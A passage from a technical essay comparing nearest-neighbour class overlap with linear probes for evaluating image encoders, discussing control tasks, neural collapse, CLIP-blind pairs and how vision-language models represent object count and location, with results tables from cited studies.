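| Masked autoencoder, B | 51.8% | 65.0% | 13.2 |
| Half-Swingers, B | 56.1% | 63.9% | 7.8 |

Both measures rank the DINO and iBOT encoders in the same order, and the probe scores only 2 to 3 points higher. For the masked autoencoder, the probe scores 13 points higher. The way Fuller and colleagues ran the nearest-neighbour test does not fully explain the masked autoencoder's low score, because they measured 78.1% for SimDINOv2, a DINO-type encoder of the same size.

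Half-Swingers is a modified masked autoencoder. During training, it receives two versions of each photograph, with different crops, alterations and hidden patches, and uses the CLS token of one version to help reconstruct both. After 100 training passes, it is ahead of the ordinary masked autoencoder by 6.4 points by nearest neighbours and 2.5 by linear probe. After more training, it is about 4 points better by nearest neighbours but 1 point worse by linear probe, so which encoder is better depends on the measure.

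The example with 100 irrelevant axes suggests an explanation for the change in ranking. To reconstruct pixels, a masked autoencoder needs details such as colour and texture, which can dominate the distances between photographs. In Half-Swingers, the CLS token also has to be useful for a differently cropped and altered version of the photograph, so such details may matter less. In line with this, Fuller and colleagues found that the CLS tokens of two versions of one photograph were easier to match in their encoders than in ordinary masked autoencoders. They did not test this explanation directly.

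Longer training can also move the two measures in opposite directions. In an ordinary masked autoencoder with weak alterations and randomly hidden patches, going from 200 to 800 passes over the training data lowered the CLS token's nearest-neighbour accuracy from 39.8% to 37.9% but raised its linear-probe accuracy from 56.8% to 60.7%.

The choice of pooling also affects nearest-neighbour accuracy more than linear-probe accuracy. For the encoder with 800 passes, averaging the patch tokens instead of using the CLS token raised nearest-neighbour accuracy by 8.5 points but linear-probe accuracy by only 0.9.

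Fuller and colleagues standardised every coordinate before searching for neighbours, so unequal scales cannot explain these differences. It also means we cannot use their values to judge the unadjusted distances in the studies of ResNet152 and Image GPT.

Neither measure predicts how well an encoder does after fine-tuning, which trains the whole network on the labels. The two encoders at the bottom of the table reach 82.4% and 82.3% accuracy after fine-tuning. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), which introduced the method, had already reported that linear-probe and fine-tuning accuracy are largely uncorrelated.

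The same study reports a linear-probe accuracy of 75.8% for its large encoder, against 77.6% for MoCo v3, which learns by comparing photographs. That is hard to reconcile with *Which Direction to Choose?* (2025), which tested how well a flat boundary separates classes. Most tokens of a masked autoencoder scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, while a DINO token reached 0.946. To choose correctly among 1,000 classes three times out of four, a linear probe needs an encoder with a lot of linearly readable information, so the low scores probably reflect which tokens the later study used and how it placed the boundaries.

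A linear probe may miss some of the class information in masked autoencoders. In a task with similar-looking classes and very few training images, *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026) found that non-linear probes based on decision trees recovered information that linear probes did not. It calls the masked autoencoder "linearly underexposed", but treats the gains from non-linear probes only as a source of hypotheses because there was so little data.

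Small differences between the two measures are hard to interpret because the probe often receives more input. In *Growing to See*, the nearest-neighbour classifier uses only the CLS token, while the probe also receives the average of the patch tokens. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* does the same for base-size encoders, and for small encoders it gives the probe CLS tokens from four layers, following the DINO study. Part of the probe's 2-to-3-point lead in the table may come from this extra input.

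### Could the probe have learned the task itself?

A common objection to probes is that high accuracy may reflect what the probe learned from its training labels more than how the network organises its hidden states. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this called a control task. Li and Subramani apply it by giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For example, "walked" might always have label 3 and "jumped" always label 7. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by learning the label for each word.

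Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, which uses random labels. For inflection, Li and Subramani found a linear-probe accuracy of 0.9 to 1.0 in most languages and a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. A probe with an accuracy of 0.95 and a selectivity of 0.5 gets 45% of the random labels right. The hidden states of different past-tense verbs evidently share something that helps the probe with the real labels but not with the random ones.

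For lemmas, selectivity was close to zero in every language, although accuracy in the early layers was often between 0.8 and 1. Li and Subramani conclude that the probe relies entirely on memorisation. But to learn a random label for "walked", the probe has to identify "walked" from its hidden state, and once it can do that, it can also learn that the lemma is "walk". So we would expect selectivity near zero even if the hidden states identified every word perfectly. Selectivity is more informative about properties that many different words share.

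Testing a probe on new examples only sometimes answers the objection that it has learned the labels by heart. It works for photographs if each has its own random label, because the labels of the training photographs don't help predict those of new ones. It works less well for words, because the same word can occur in both the training and the test data. It also fails for photographs if the labels group several classes together. Suppose a probe has to tell animals from artefacts. If it can recognise all 300 ImageNet classes in the ResNet152 study, it can learn one by one which of them are animals, even if the hidden states of different animals have nothing in common. A fitting control task would be to divide the 300 classes into two random groups and see how well a probe learns to tell the groups apart.

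Class overlap has no weights to train, so it cannot learn a list of animals, but the same control is still useful. At layer 151 of ResNet152, 72% of a photograph's neighbours share its class, and therefore any group that contains that class. If we divide the classes into two random groups of equal size, about half of the remaining 28% will also be in the photograph's group by chance, so the overlap with these meaningless groups will be about 0.86. Only an overlap well above 0.86 with the labels "animal" and "artefact" would be evidence that the layer places different animals near one another.

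In an early layer, the nearest neighbours of one occurrence of "walked" are likely to be other occurrences of "walked", which share its random label. Class overlap could then be high because words repeat. A simple remedy would be to exclude neighbours that are the same word, much as Valeriani and colleagues excluded neighbours from the same protein family.

Another reply is to use a probe too simple to learn much by itself, such as a linear one trained on few examples. How simple to make it is a matter of judgement that affects the result. Zhou and Srikumar (2023), in *METAPROBE*, therefore trained 1,010 classifiers, from linear ones to two-layer neural networks, for each combination of language dataset and representation, and recorded how often they predicted each label for an example. If 90 out of 100 classifiers choose the same label, the prediction depends little on which one is used,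 but if they split evenly, a single probe's prediction is weak evidence about the hidden state.

Class overlap doesn't require choosing a classifier, but researchers still have to make other choices, such as k, the distance measure and the pooling, and they can tune these to the labels too. *Growing to See* tries four values of k and reports the best accuracy on the validation photographs. Fuller and colleagues also choose k on the photographs they use for evaluation. Such tuning can inflate the result, but far less than fitting hundreds of thousands of weights to the test labels would.

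If a probe predicts the labels of new photographs, the hidden states must contain something that correlates with those labels, because a probe cannot create information. But the original pixels contain at least as much information about the photograph as any hidden state computed from them. Probes therefore need the same two baselines as class overlap, the input and an untrained network.

The snow in husky photographs is a problem for probes as well as for class overlap. A probe may rely on the snow, and testing it on new photographs won't reveal this if the new huskies are in snow too.

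### When to use each measure

Class overlap suits questions about similarity itself. A biologist who searches for a protein's relatives among its nearest neighbours will miss any that are far away, even if a trained probe could identify them. *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It uses a linear probe to test how accessible information about a video's action is, and a search for similar videos to test whether neighbours are semantically related.

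Neighbour-based measures also let researchers compare encoders without training a classifier. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026) uses them for this reason to compare two masked autoencoders, one trained on cuneiform and one on ImageNet, on 218 classes of cuneiform signs. With k = 10, the cuneiform encoder reached an accuracy of 16.29%, against 7.79% for the ImageNet encoder, and it was ahead at every k from 1 to 20. Both accuracies are low, so the comparison shows which encoder has the better neighbours for this task, but not how accurate a trained classifier could be with either.

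A linear probe is better than class overlap for finding out whether information is present at all. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) adds that a probe takes little compute to train, resembles how people use an encoder in practice, and has so little power that its accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the representation. It also reports that a small neural network can do better than a linear probe, so low linear-probe accuracy does not show that the information is absent.

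Another reason to prefer probes is that transformer layers, like probes, can amplify some directions and suppress others, because each layer multiplies the hidden states by learned weight matrices. In the example with 101 numbers, the next layer could easily pick out the cat–dog axis, even though the lists of neighbours hardly ever separate cats from dogs. A low class overlap is therefore weak evidence that later layers cannot use a property.

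Neither class overlap nor a linear probe shows whether later layers use the class information. Li and Subramani also tried steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state to change a property such as the tense. This changed the probe's predictions by 0.9 to 1.0 on average, but that doesn't show whether it changed the text the language model produced. The next layer might give the cat–dog axis a weight of zero. A probe would still classify every photograph correctly, and adding a vector along that axis would still change the probe's answer from "cat" to "dog", but the network's output would stay the same.

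## Why does class overlap miss count, location and written text?

Class overlap uses only each photograph's hidden state and class label. The hidden state may encode the number of dogs in the photograph, their position and the words on a sign, but a high class overlap is not evidence that it does.

### Exchanging hidden states within a class

Suppose we randomly shuffle one layer's hidden states among the whippet photographs, and do the same within every other class. The photograph of three whippets beside the barber's sign might then get the hidden state that the network computed for one whippet in a field.

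Class overlap stays the same. The points have not moved, and each one still belongs to a photograph of the same class, so its nearest neighbours have the same labels.

The formula gives the same result. Let A[i, j] be the neighbour table, G[i, j] the label table and π(i) the photograph whose hidden state photograph i receives. After the exchange, j is a neighbour of i if π(j) was a neighbour of π(i). Because the exchange stays within classes, G[i, j] = G[π(i), π(j)]. The sum in the formula for class overlap is then

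Σᵢ Σⱼ A[π(i), π(j)] G[π(i), π(j)] = Σᵢ Σⱼ A[i, j] G[i, j]

Both sides contain the same terms in a different order.

Suppose every breed has 300 photographs, 60 for each number of dogs from one to five, and a linear probe identifies the number from the original hidden states without error. After the exchange, a hidden state from a picture of three dogs is equally likely to belong to a photograph with one, two, three, four or five. Even if we retrain the probe, its accuracy on new photographs falls to chance, about 20%. The same happens to a probe for the dogs' position or for the words on a sign.

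If we exchanged hidden states among photographs of the same breed, a probe for the breed would do as well as before because, like class overlap, it uses only hidden states and class labels. Layer-to-layer overlap would change, since it follows individual photographs. If all of a photograph's 30 neighbours share its class at two layers, and we exchange the hidden states within the class at one of them, only about 10% of the neighbours (30/299) will match. But that drop would look the same whether the hidden states no longer matched the photographs' dog counts or their brightness.

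No real network shuffles its hidden states like this. But a layer that encodes the number of dogs can have the same class overlap as one that doesn't, so we need a different test to tell which kind a real layer is.

### Collapsed classes and widely spaced counts

A layer could even reach a perfect class overlap by discarding everything except the class. Suppose it gives every whippet photograph one hidden state and every husky photograph another. As long as each class has more than k photographs, all of a photograph's neighbours share its label and the overlap is 1. No probe could then recover the number of dogs, because photographs of one whippet and of five have identical hidden states. With 300 equally common classes, such a hidden state holds log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits about the photograph. Encoding one of five equally common dog counts as well would take another 2.3 bits.

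Image classifiers come close to this after long training. Once a network classifies all its training inputs correctly, further training pulls the last-layer hidden states of each class towards a single point. Researchers call this tendency neural collapse (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, 2023).

Adding information about the number of dogs can also lower the overlap. Take 25 whippet photographs and 25 husky photographs, five for each number of dogs from one to five, and let k = 10. At one layer the hidden state is a single number, 0 for whippets and 1 for huskies, and the overlap is 1. The next layer keeps this number and adds a second, equal to ten times the number of dogs. A photograph of three whippets lies at (0, 30). Its nearest neighbours are the four other photographs of three whippets, at a distance of 0, and the five photographs of three huskies, at a distance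 of 1. The tenth neighbour is a photograph of two or four whippets, at a distance of 10. Five of the ten neighbours therefore show the same breed. This is true for every other photograph too, so the overlap is 0.5, close to the chance level of 24/49, or about 0.49.

The second layer still encodes the breed exactly, along with the number of dogs. A researcher who chose the layer with the highest class overlap would end up with the one that doesn't encode the number.

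This effect depends on how many photographs match in both breed and count. If there were 60 photographs of three whippets instead of only five such photographs, they would fill the whole list of neighbours and the overlap would stay at 1. But photographs also vary in position, lighting and background, and few in a real collection match in all of these as well as in count.

### Labels, distances and pooling

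The exchange argument is about what the labels leave out. If a researcher labelled the photographs by number of dogs instead of breed, the exchange would change the overlap, but two other problems would remain.

One reason is that other differences between the photographs can dominate the distances, as the 100 irrelevant axes did in the earlier example. Real encoders show signs of this even for class. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) reports that in SigLIP and SigLIP 2, many pairs of images from the same class are less similar than some pairs from different classes. The paper describes this as normal and even desirable in a general-purpose encoder. That seems right, since an encoder also used for questions about colour or background has to respond to both. An encoder can therefore represent a property without that property determining which images are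 neighbours.

Class overlap may also miss an object's orientation. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, tested whether image encoders discard orientation, as earlier work had suggested. They rotated photographs in steps of one degree and ran each version through the encoders of several vision-language models. A linear regression trained on 80% of the versions predicted the angle of the rest with an average error below 3°, although the models answered questions about the angle poorly. The information was spread thinly over tens of thousands of numbers.

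This result is limited because each regression used versions of a single scene, and most test angles were within a degree or two of a training angle. It shows that an encoder's output changes regularly as a picture turns, but not that one probe could read the orientation of any dog in any photograph. It also shows how much the nearest neighbours depend on the collection. Among 180 versions of one photograph, the nearest neighbours are probably those at similar angles. In a collection of ordinary photographs, everything else that varies would also affect which neighbours are nearest.

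The other problem is pooling. When the image tokens enter a transformer, each vector is the sum of a content vector cₜ and a vector pₜ for the token's place. The average over T tokens is

(1/T) Σₜ (cₜ + pₜ) = (1/T) Σₜ cₜ + (1/T) Σₜ pₜ

The last term is the same for every picture of the same size, and the term before it does not depend on where the content was. If we swapped the dogs on the left with the sign on the right, the average would not change. Later layers combine content and position in more complicated ways, so their average may retain some of the layout, but not necessarily. Averaging can also lose the count, because one large whippet and three small ones can cover the same number of tokens.

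### Image pairs that CLIP places close together

The most direct evidence that close neighbours can differ in count, position and text comes from CLIP. OpenAI trained this image encoder together with a text encoder so that a photograph and its caption get similar vectors. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched ImageNet and a collection of web pictures for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. They called these CLIP-blind pairs and wrote 300 questions about the differences within 150 of them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

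Tong and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the questions into nine kinds, including count, position and text. They built a second test with 15 pairs of pictures for each kind. An encoder has to match both pictures in a pair to the right captions, which guessing achieves 25% of the time. The table shows some of their results and each encoder's accuracy on ImageNet without further training.

| Encoder (input width in pixels) | ImageNet | Count | Position | Text | All nine kinds |
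|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L (224) | 75.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 19.3% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-H (224) | 80.6% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 25.2% |
| EVA02 (224) | 82.0% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| SigLIP (224) | 82.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 37.8% |
| DFN ViT-H (224) | 83.4% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 13.3% | 39.3% |
| DFN ViT-H (378) | 84.4% | 33.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 34.8% |

Later encoders do better overall, but none of the ten that Tong and colleagues tested got more than six of the 15 count pairs right, five of the 15 position pairs or four of the 15 text pairs. ImageNet accuracy does not reliably predict these scores. For example, the DFN encoder with larger input is more accurate on ImageNet than the version with smaller input, but gets fewer pairs right across all nine kinds. Each kind has only 15 pairs, so a single pair changes its score by 6.7 percentage points and small differences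 mean little.

The progress of later encoders is hard to judge from these pairs because they were chosen using the original CLIP, as *un2CLIP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out. Another encoder may have its own blind pairs that this test does not contain. Because the pairs were selected, they also show what can happen among close neighbours but not how often it happens.

Several groups have since retrained CLIP to separate such pairs, and all report improvements. *un2CLIP* freezes an image generator that redraws pictures from their CLIP vectors, then adjusts the CLIP encoder so that the redrawn pictures come closer to the originals. An encoder with collapsed classes would do badly at this, because its vectors wouldn't specify whether to draw one dog or three. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) aligns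 CLIP's vectors with DINOv2's, and *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) trains on edited pictures and long captions.

For written text, the size of the input image may matter more than the encoder. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) combines different encoders with the same language model. On a document test with images 224 pixels wide, the combined model scores 14.2 with CLIP and 15.7 with a SigLIP 2 encoder. With images 384 pixels wide, the SigLIP 2 score rises to 24.6.

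CLIP still keeps some difference between the two pictures in a blind pair, because vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are 0.32 apart. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, argue that much of the detail survives elsewhere in the encoder. CLIP compares a picture with a caption through a single vector, which it takes from the CLS token. LLaVA-1.5 uses the same encoder with the same weights, but its language model receives all 576 patch tokens. On the caption pairs from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, LLaVA-1.5 gets 49.6% right, compared with 20.7% for CLIP.

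The gap is larger for position. In one test, each pair of pictures shows the same two objects with their left-right order swapped. LLaVA-1.5 matches both pictures to the correct captions in 93.2% of pairs, and CLIP does so in only 1.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. CLIP still matches 49.0% of the individual pictures correctly, so it must assign the same caption to both pictures in about 94% of pairs. The assignment therefore hardly depends on the layout.

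Li, Koh and Du then retrained LLaVA-1.5 with only the CLS token as input. It scored 8.7% on these pairs, while a version trained in the same way with all the patch tokens scored 68.9%. They also trained CLIP to use an average of its patch tokens, and it scored 9.7%. The score rose to 22.3% when they rotated each token's vector by an amount that depends on its position before averaging. Unlike adding a vector, rotation can make the average differ between two layouts. But 22.3% is still below chance, so position was much easier to recover from the separate tokens than from the CLS token or an average of the patch tokens.

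A single vector can do well if the model's input includes the question when it computes the vector. Li, Koh and Du turned LLaVA-1.5 into an encoder that produces one vector for a picture and a prompt together. It matched 95.1% of the pairs when the prompt included the question about left and right, but none when the prompt was "Represent the given image". Class overlap measured at a token before the question, such as the end-of-image token, cannot benefit from the question.

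### Subclasses under coarser labels

CLIP learned from captions, which sometimes mention how many dogs are in an image. A classifier learns from labels that never do, so training might erase differences in number. Two studies tested whether training erases unlabelled differences, but they looked at kind instead of number. They trained networks on coarse labels and then looked for the finer classes in the networks' representations.

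Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five unrelated pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The last layer formed five clusters, as neural collapse predicts. But within each cluster, the two original classes formed separate groups, even after 1,000 passes over the training data. Yang and colleagues found these groups without using the original labels and trained a linear probe to recognise them. After they matched each group to the class that fitted best, the probe was right on more than 93% of new pictures, about as accurate as a network trained on all ten labels.

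Class overlap with the five coarse labels would be close to 1 whether or not these groups existed. Overlap with the ten original labels could also be high, even though the groups lie very close together, because a list of neighbours depends only on the order of the distances. A class can therefore look like a single point and still have its photographs arranged by what they show.

Classes merged under one label are less distinct when they resemble each other. Yang and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-100 with its 100 classes merged into 20 natural groups. Bicycles mixed with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, while buses and trains stayed apart from bicycles. The classes separated much better when they were merged at random. The effect also depends on the network, as Yang and colleagues did not find it in VGG on the merged CIFAR-10 classes.

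In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) found the same contrast on ImageNet photographs. They trained networks on 13 broad categories, each made up of four ImageNet classes, then divided the hidden states of each category into clusters and compared the clusters with the four classes. For natural categories the match was poor at every layer, though better than chance. It was much better when they assigned the classes to categories at random. They suggest that a network can recognise a natural category by features its classes share, but has to learn separate features for each class when the classes have little in common.

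Photographs of one whippet have nearly everything in common with photographs of three, so this explanation would predict that a network that learned only breeds groups them only weakly by number. Neither study tested that. Even if the grouping were weak, the number might still be readable from the representation. In a ResNet-50 trained on the random categories, Nguyen and Kornblith found that the accuracy of a linear probe for the original classes rose almost steadily with depth, while the match between clusters and classes went up and down.

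Differences within a class can matter in practice. Nguyen and Kornblith cite a study of chest X-rays by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, in which many of the X-rays labelled as a collapsed lung showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network that only detects the drain is useless for diagnosis, because the patient is already being treated. The network's class overlap could still be high, and exchanging the hidden states of collapsed-lung X-rays with and without a drain would not change that overlap.

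### Is this a fault of the measure?

Class labels can carry some information about count and text. Nearly all images in ImageNet's menu and web site classes contain writing, and another dataset might have one class for single birds and another for flocks. If a layer groups such classes well, its hidden states hold some information about text or count.

Class does give some information about whether an image contains text, but only what can be predicted from the class itself. Suppose half of a collection is menus, all of which contain text, and the other half is whippet photographs, 10% of which contain text. A probe that recognised only the class would predict "text" for every menu and "no text" for every whippet photograph, and would be right 95% of the time. It would miss every sign in the whippet photographs, including the one that reads BARBER. The within-class exchange does not change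 this 95% accuracy, so only accuracy above 95% would show that the layer encodes something about text beyond the class.

In the exchange argument, the fault lies with the class labels rather than with counting neighbours. The formula works with any reference, so other references can record what class labels omit, and Serra and colleagues already used captions as well as classes. But changing the reference cannot make the number of objects dominate the distances, or restore a layout that pooling has removed.

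Serra and colleagues present neighbourhood overlap only as a test of one chosen property at a time. Doimo and colleagues studied classifiers, and describe their early layers as removing structure that is irrelevant to classification. A network that only has to name the object doesn't need that structure.

In Chameleon and Emu3, Serra and colleagues found several tokens that receive a lot of attention but have a class overlap near zero, and concluded that these tokens "do not encode meaningful semantic content". This conclusion is too broad, because a token whose hidden states were arranged perfectly by the number of animals, but randomly by species, would also have an overlap near zero. A high overlap can mislead too. When the text in Chameleon-7B had no access to the image tokens, class overlap did not fall, but the model answered fewer questions correctly.

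## Do hidden states hold the number and location of objects?

Vision-language models often miscount. *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on pictures of one to ten black dots on a white canvas. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the right number for 76% of the pictures and LLaVA-1.5-7B for 24%, compared with about 10% for guessing. But a model that answers wrongly may still hold the right number in its hidden states.

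Suppose a model reports two whippets when the photograph shows three. The image tokens may never have held the correct number. They may have held it, but attention may not have carried it to the answer position, the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the first word of its reply. Or the correct number may have reached the answer position, but the model still replied "two". Researchers can tell these failures apart by probing the image tokens and the answer position and comparing the results with the reply.

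In simple pictures, image tokens usually hold the number of objects, and models that miscount mostly fail at a later step. The tokens also hold location, but largely through their order, which is lost when the tokens are averaged.

### The number from the encoder to the reply

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes at three stages of several vision-language models: after the image encoder, after the projector that converts the encoder's vectors for the language model, and at the language model's output. At each stage, they averaged the hidden states over the tokens. They also asked the models the same questions in words, with a list of possible answers.

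The counting and spatial-relation tasks use PaintSkills, a set of artificial images. The counting images show one to four objects, and the relation images show one object above, below, left or right of another. The table gives the accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B in per cent.

| Property | Chance | Encoder | Projector | Language model output | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object class (Pascal VOC) | 6.6 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
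| Dog breed (Stanford Dogs) | 6.6 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Number of objects | 25 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Spatial relation | 25 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

After the encoder, the number of objects is about as readable as the breed. At the language model's output, the probe still gets the number right in 81% of images but the breed in only 26%. So a model can lose more of the class than of the number, at least when the classes are as fine as dog breeds. Because this comparison is by stage, it doesn't show in which layers of the language model either property becomes harder to read.

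The probe at LLaVA-1.5's output and the model's reply both get the number right 81% of the time. If the model had the number at its output but named it wrongly, the probe would do better than the reply, so the equal scores suggest that the number fails to be passed on somewhere inside the language model. InstructBLIP, another model in the study, more clearly fails to report information present at its output when it has to name bird species. The probe there is right for 60.7% of the pictures, but the reply is right for only 13%.

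The counting result also shows that an average over tokens can keep the number. Suppose that some direction w in the hidden states gives w · xₜ = 1 for every token that shows part of a dog and 0 for every other token. For the average x̄ over T tokens,

w · x̄ = (1/T) Σₜ w · xₜ = n/T

where n is the number of tokens that show a dog. If each dog covers 20 of 576 tokens, three dogs give 60/576, or about 0.10, and one dog gives about 0.03, so a linear probe can tell them apart. But this direction really measures area, so we would expect the number to be harder to read from averages of ordinary photographs, where dogs differ in size.

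For spatial relations, the probes after the encoder and projector are only about 50% accurate. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, and suggest that its training captions rarely mentioned how objects are arranged. But the model's own replies are right 63% of the time, and those of the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B 74% of the time. The language model can't have guessed these answers from the question, because a version without any image input scored 25.6%. It gets all its information about the picture from the projector's tokens, so these must hold more about the relation than the probe recovered from their average.

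### The count among the image tokens

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, used patching instead of trained probes to find which tokens hold the count. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B artificial images of one to nine simple shapes. Zeroing the hidden states of the image tokens lowered the probability of the correct number by 0.65 on average, while zeroing those of the question tokens lowered it by 0.05.

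Hidden states of all zeros don't occur in a normal run, so part of the first drop may be damage. Swapping hidden states between two images with different numbers of shapes avoids this problem. Hasani and colleagues scored the swaps by averaging the rise in the probability of the new image's number and the fall in the probability of the original answer. Swaps at the image tokens scored 0.57, and swaps at the question's tokens scored 0.03. The model evidently uses a count it formed at the image tokens, before it reached the question.

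They then moved the hidden states of individual objects into a separate run, with a simple placeholder image and a question about how many objects there were. In images of five objects, the model's answer roughly matched the object's place in the token sequence. The model gave "3" a probability of 0.71 for the third object and "5" a probability of 0.76 for the fifth, but the fourth object produced "5" more often than "4". The hidden states seem to hold a running count, and the total is most often near the last object, towards the lower right of the picture.

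The supplement to *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* describes a test of how the model gets from these running counts to its answer. If the model reports the largest running count it finds, replacing k of the objects in one image with objects from another should give

answer = max(N_source, N_target − k)

where N_source and N_target are the numbers of objects in the two images. For example, putting two objects from an image of eight into an image of five should give max(8, 3) = 8, although the image still has five objects. With k = 2 and the question after the image, Qwen2.5-VL gave the predicted number an average probability of 0.77, and InternVL3.5 gave it 0.73.

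Tokens that show only background also hold the count. In the largest images, moving background tokens into the separate run gave the correct number a probability of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for object tokens. In the smallest images, which had little free space, object tokens did slightly better, with 0.48 against 0.44. The image encoder passes information between all parts of a picture, so a background token can carry information about the whole picture. A researcher who examined only the tokens inside boxes around the objects could therefore miss much of the count. Examining a single fixed token could also miss it, because the last object may lie anywhere.

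Che and colleagues traced the layer at which the count leaves the image tokens of the same model. They made 100 pairs of dot pictures in which the two pictures had different numbers of dots but otherwise the same layout. They patched chosen tokens, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed to the other picture's number.

Before layer 15 of 28, replacing the image tokens reliably changed the answer. From layer 15 on, replacing them had much less effect, while replacing the last prompt token had a growing effect that peaked at layer 23. Replacing the words of the question had almost no effect at any layer. The count therefore goes from the image tokens to the last prompt token without passing through the words of the question.

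Che and colleagues also applied the model's final output step to the hidden states of earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. The correct number entered the ten most probable tokens between layers 19 and 26, and came first at layers 27 and 28.

This timing is compatible with the supplement by Hasani and colleagues, even though the supplement places the count signal mainly in the middle and late layers of the image tokens. An image token can still hold the count at layer 20, after the count has reached the answer position. Moving the token's hidden state into a new run would then reveal the count, but replacing it in the original run would no longer change the answer.

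Both groups varied only the number in these swaps, so there is no matching curve for class. In the nearest comparison, Salazar and colleagues found earlier that Qwen3-VL-4B, a different model, takes an object's name directly from the image tokens. So number and name may take similar routes, but nobody has shown this using the same model and pictures for both.

Che and colleagues also mapped the hidden states in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbours close together. Pictures with zero to four dots formed a separate group for each count, while the groups for higher counts increasingly overlapped. Pictures with few dots would therefore often have neighbours with the same count. But these pictures differ in little except the number and position of the dots, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

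### Counting past the training range

Simple pictures can make a probe look better than it is. Che and colleagues warn that a linear probe can read the number of objects from such pictures with over 99% accuracy before the language model has processed them. For example, if all the dots are black and the same size, their number can be worked out from the picture's total darkness. A probe is useful only if such a shortcut can't explain its results.

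Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, made the task harder by using Go boards with black and white stones and asking only for the number of black ones. They trained a small vision-language model from scratch, with two layers each in its image encoder and language model. During training, it learned to count up to 99 characters in text but saw boards with at most 49 black stones.

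On new boards with up to 49 black stones, the model always gave the right number. From 50 on, its accuracy fell to 0%, although it still counted perfectly in text up to 99.

The encoder was not the problem, because its image tokens held the number of black stones. Each stone filled exactly one of the 361 tokens, and Pang and colleagues trained a linear probe to decide whether each token showed a black stone. The training boards had at most 49 black stones, but the sum of the probe's decisions was almost exactly right on boards with up to 120. When the researchers masked one to five of the tokens that the probe had identified as black stones, on boards within the training range, the model's answer fell by exactly that number.

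However, the researchers did the adding themselves. The probe shows that the encoder distinguishes individual stones on a crowded board, but no hidden state needs to hold the number 75 for the sum to be right. A second task gives better evidence that the language model represents quantity. The model had to determine whether a board contained as many stones as a text had characters, and the training examples again had at most 49 stones. It still got more than 70% right between 50 and 99, against a chance level of 50%, and fell to chance above 100. Linear probes could also recover the quantity throughout the language model's layers.

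On this evidence, the small model encodes the stones and passes on some information about their quantity, but fails to answer. Pang and colleagues propose that it learns separate scales for quantities in pictures and in text, and connects them only for numbers it has seen in both. A simpler explanation is that the model may have learned that answers above 49 don't follow a picture, because training on boards never rewarded it for one. Both explanations fit the collapse at 50, though the model's partial success at comparing the two kinds of input suggests some connection between the scales.

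Pang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-VL-32B, a large model trained by others, when they tested it on smaller boards with up to 20 black stones. The model also made some errors at the earlier steps, but most of the loss again came when it had to turn the quantity into a number word.

Larger models also count worse as the number of objects grows. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) tested models from the Qwen, Kimi and InternVL families on up to 50 objects. Most were off by less than 10% on average when there were fewer than ten objects, but the error grew quickly beyond 30. Changing how strongly the language model attends to the image tokens improved counting only modestly, so more attention alone does not fix the errors.

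### Location in the order of the image tokens

LLaVA-1.5 divides a picture into 24 rows of 24 image tokens. If a whippet's head is in row 12, column 3, it falls on token 11 × 24 + 3 = 267. The same head on the right of the picture, in row 12, column 22, falls on token 286. The vectors at the two positions could be identical, because the language model can get the head's location from the token's position in the sequence. So no single hidden state has to contain an object's location.

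Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, tested this by shuffling the image tokens just before they entered the language model. Each model had to list the objects in photographs from MS-COCO and, in a separate task, give the coordinates of a box around a named object.

They scored each box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. The location score is the percentage of boxes that score above a threshold, averaged over thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Neither task has a fixed chance level, so the scores without shuffling serve as the baseline.

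| Model | Task | No shuffling | All image tokens shuffled | Only the object's tokens shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Location | 35.3 | 1.9 | 35.3 |
| | Class | 58.1 | 62.4 | 58.4 |
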